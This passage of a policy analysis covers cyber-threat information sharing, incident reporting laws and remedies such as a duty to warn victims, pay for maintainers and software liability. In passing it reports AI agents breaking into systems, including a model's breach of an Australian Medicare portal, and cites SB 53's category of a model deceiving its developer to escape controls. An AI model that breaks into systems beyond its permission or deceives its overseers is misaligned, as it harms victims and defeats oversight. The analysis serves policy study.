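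The closest thing to evidence is Michael Daniel's remark to Roll Call that he hadn't seen much change in sharing without a long-term extension. But the members of his Cyber Threat Alliance are security companies that share threat information as part of their business, and a hospital's lawyers might have been more cautious.

Even good figures on sharing during the lapses would be hard to interpret. The first lapse began on the same day as a government shutdown, so sharing might have dropped because officials were absent rather than because lawyers were worried. The second lasted only from a Saturday to the following Tuesday. Companies could also reasonably expect Congress to restore the Act, and perhaps to cover the gap retroactively.

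Others expect a longer lapse to do more damage. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that without the Act "the lawyers get a veto over the threat feeds". The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) raised the possibility that private exchanges of threat information, and even the market for some security services, could collapse. The report said AIS might survive, because DHS was already building the system under other legal powers before the Act passed.

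Daniel's account suggests that few lawyers at security companies used their veto in 2025. But a company may continue an existing arrangement for six weeks and still refuse to join a new one while the law's future is in doubt. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that repeated lapses undermine the certainty needed to modernise sharing. If so, the lapses would harm new bodies such as Gold Eagle before established ones.

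### Who already has a duty to report?

Several governments already require some reports. The main US federal reporting law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), will not take effect for companies until there is a final rule. California's SB 53 covers developers of the most capable AI models, while European and Chinese rules cover makers of digital products.

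| | Who reports what | To whom | How fast | Penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Product makers: flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover | 11 September 2026 |
| China's vulnerability rules | Product makers: flaws in their products | The industry ministry | 48 hours | Fines under the Cybersecurity Law | 1 September 2021 |
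| CIRCIA | Infrastructure operators: substantial incidents and ransom payments | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | A subpoena, then court action | Awaiting final rule |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier AI developers: "critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers | 1 January 2026 |

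#### Europe and China

The European duty applies to American companies that sell products in the EU. After the first two reports, the maker has to send a final one within 14 days of having a fix or a workaround. Because the duty covers only exploited flaws, a company whose AI model finds 400 bugs in its own product has to report only those it learns attackers are using. This keeps the number of reports manageable and means governments don't collect a list of every unpatched flaw in Europe.

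Dozens of security experts nevertheless objected to an earlier draft in an open letter in 2023. They feared that many government bodies would learn of unpatched flaws, which spies might use or thieves might steal. The final law lets a national response team delay passing on a report for a good security reason. It also exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, and organisations that support open-source projects from all fines.

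China goes much further, requiring product makers to tell its industry ministry about a flaw within 48 hours, even if nobody has exploited it. Few companies can write and test a patch that quickly. The rules also forbid giving details of unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, that the ministry shares reports with bodies linked to China's main civilian spy agency. Under such a duty, state hackers may learn of a flaw before most users can protect themselves.

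It can also discourage ordinary coordinated disclosure. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, and told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the program and could write the patch. The ministry then suspended a threat-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry too.

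#### CIRCIA and the state laws

CISA's draft rule of April 2024 would apply CIRCIA to about 316,000 organisations. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version, which Bureaucracy Times reports has been under White House review since 1 October 2026. The law sets no automatic fine for failing to report. CISA would first ask for the missing information, then issue a subpoena, and could finally ask the Justice Department to go to court.

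CIRCIA would also bar anyone from using a company's report itself as evidence in a lawsuit. The 2015 Sharing Act has no such specific ban for voluntary reports, so a company could have better protection for a required report than for a voluntary one.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is doubtful whether the Medicare breach would qualify. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

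### Would a duty have warned the victims?

None of these laws would clearly have made OpenAI warn Services Australia. The European law requires makers to report flaws in their own products, and the Medicare portal wasn't OpenAI's product. CIRCIA requires victims to report, but Services Australia didn't know it was a victim. SB 53 would at most have required OpenAI to report to California.

A more useful rule would require an AI developer to tell the victim within 72 hours of learning that its model had broken in. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so Services Australia would have heard by 15 August instead of 10 September. That would have cut the delay from 84 days to 58.

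Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) notes that OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed break-outs by their agents weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. This supports a duty to report, because voluntary notice looks unreliable when the developer caused the harm.

Older laws give some evidence that a duty to warn can help. US states began requiring companies to tell people about stolen personal data at different times, so Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti could compare states with and without such laws. In 2011 they estimated that the laws had reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%. The effect is modest, but the study measured harm, which the audits of voluntary sharing don't. This evidence supports a duty to warn victims more than a duty to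 report to a government.

A deadline that begins when a developer discovers a breach has a serious drawback, since it gives the developer a reason not to look for breaches. If every discovery could lead to a fine, the next company might search its old test runs less carefully than OpenAI did. Lawmakers could require developers to keep and review records of what their agents do, and fine only those that find a breach and then delay reporting it.

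### The White House task force and the Paris Call

The federal government is still deciding how much to require. The White House task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), so it has until about mid-February 2027. It asked the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models and accountability for them.

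The discussion on 12 November covered AI developers as well as infrastructure operators' legal fears. Vice chair Emil Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. It is unclear from Reuters' description of the administration's account whether these standards would be compulsory. Stricter rules for developers would make sense, because a developer may be reporting what its own model did to somebody else, whereas a bank that reports an attack is usually the victim.

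CISA's absence from the task force is a practical problem for both groups. Under CIRCIA, compulsory reports go to CISA, and CISA's parent department runs the protected channel for voluntary ones. If the task force designs new reporting rules without CISA, it could create a third channel that doesn't fit with the other two.

Congress may not be in a hurry to add rules. White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* reports that members of a House cybersecurity subcommittee indicated at a hearing on 2 December that existing law may already offer suitable ways to deal with AI-driven attacks.

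The main new international promise is weaker than any of the laws. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises shared alerts about serious incidents. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Call sets no deadline, so OpenAI could have waited 29 days to warn Services Australia without clearly breaking it. It could still be useful if the signatories agree whom to phone and publish how long each alert took. Like the two banks, they would then have some way to notice who was holding back.

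### Which remedy would help most?

Paying the people who write the patches is the most direct remedy for unpatched flaws in open-source software. For break-ins by AI agents, a narrow duty to warn victims would probably do more than another voluntary body. Legal protection supports both but is unlikely to achieve much alone, and software liability would work more slowly.

#### A duty to report

American companies already have many reports to file. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations for private companies, 48 of which require incident reports, which go to 27 agencies. A financial company may have to follow several of 15 such regulations, each with its own definitions and deadlines. Participants in GAO's industry panels complained that duplicate reports take time away from responding to the attack. The obvious solution is one report that agencies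 share with one another, and CISA has said it will explore something like this for banks under CIRCIA. Until such a system exists, new reporting duties would add to victims' work while they are responding to an attack.

The duty to report should also exclude unexploited flaws. If a government required a report on every flaw AI finds, it would receive far more reports than it could check, and attackers would want to steal them.

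Congress could instead require only security companies and cloud providers to share threat information, an option that the Congressional Research Service raises. These companies see attacks on thousands of customers, and one company's contributions to AIS in 2024 show how much a single large source can add. But many of them sell that information, and if they had to give it away, they would have less reason to pay analysts to collect it.

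#### Legal protection

Renewing the 2015 Sharing Act for ten years would cost little and would remove a reason for lawyers to object to sharing. The think tank ITIF wants Congress to extend the Act for several years and prevent a government shutdown from interrupting it again. But renewal would make sharing less risky without making it more rewarding, and AIS lost most of its participants while the Act's protection was in force.

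American aviation offers a stronger incentive. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which doesn't regulate them. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty. Unlike the bank in the earlier example, the pilot gains something by reporting. A bank regulator could similarly reduce the penalty for flaws that a bank reports before anyone exploits them. This might let some careless banks off too lightly, so the regulator should exclude deliberate violations, as the aviation programme does, and flaws a bank has known about for months.

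#### Money for maintainers

Funding maintainers may do more than sending them more information. AIS costs about $12 million a year, which could employ 80 maintainers at an assumed cost of $150,000 each. If each worked 1,600 hours a year and a repair took 50 hours, they would fix 2,560 flaws a year. That is more than half of the flaws that Anthropic had reported but had not learned were patched. The repair backlog is therefore small enough for a government to reduce noticeably. This isn't an argument for closing AIS, which serves a different purpose.

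Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency has paid for work on open-source software since 2022, and curl was one of the first projects it supported. It is difficult to find people the maintainers can trust. In 2024 a programmer discovered that a helpful contributor to XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, had spent years gaining the trust of its tired maintainer and then hidden a back door in the software. Paying existing maintainers for more of their time is safer than sending them strangers, but some volunteers have other jobs and don't want more hours.

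#### Software liability

Katie Moussouris concludes in her Luta Security article that voluntary investment in security is clearly insufficient. She suggests liability laws for commercial software, and also that customers write liability into their purchase contracts. A large hospital group could do the latter now, but a small clinic that depends on one supplier probably couldn't, so it would gain more from a law.

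New European product-liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, will provide a partial test. They treat software as a product. Someone injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that the maker was negligent, and missing security updates can count as a defect. The rules exclude free open-source software that developers supply outside a business. They also don't let a hacked company claim for its own lost revenue, so the victim will still bear much of the cost of an ordinary cyberattack.

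Liability could discourage sharing. A company that scans its own product with an AI model may find 400 flaws, and the record of any it hasn't fixed could become evidence in a later lawsuit, so its lawyers might prefer that it never ran the scan. A law could give the company a defence if it searched regularly, repaired the most dangerous flaws by a deadline and told customers how to protect themselves from the rest. The deadline would need to be short enough to protect customers but long enough for an honest company to meet after finding 400 flaws at once.
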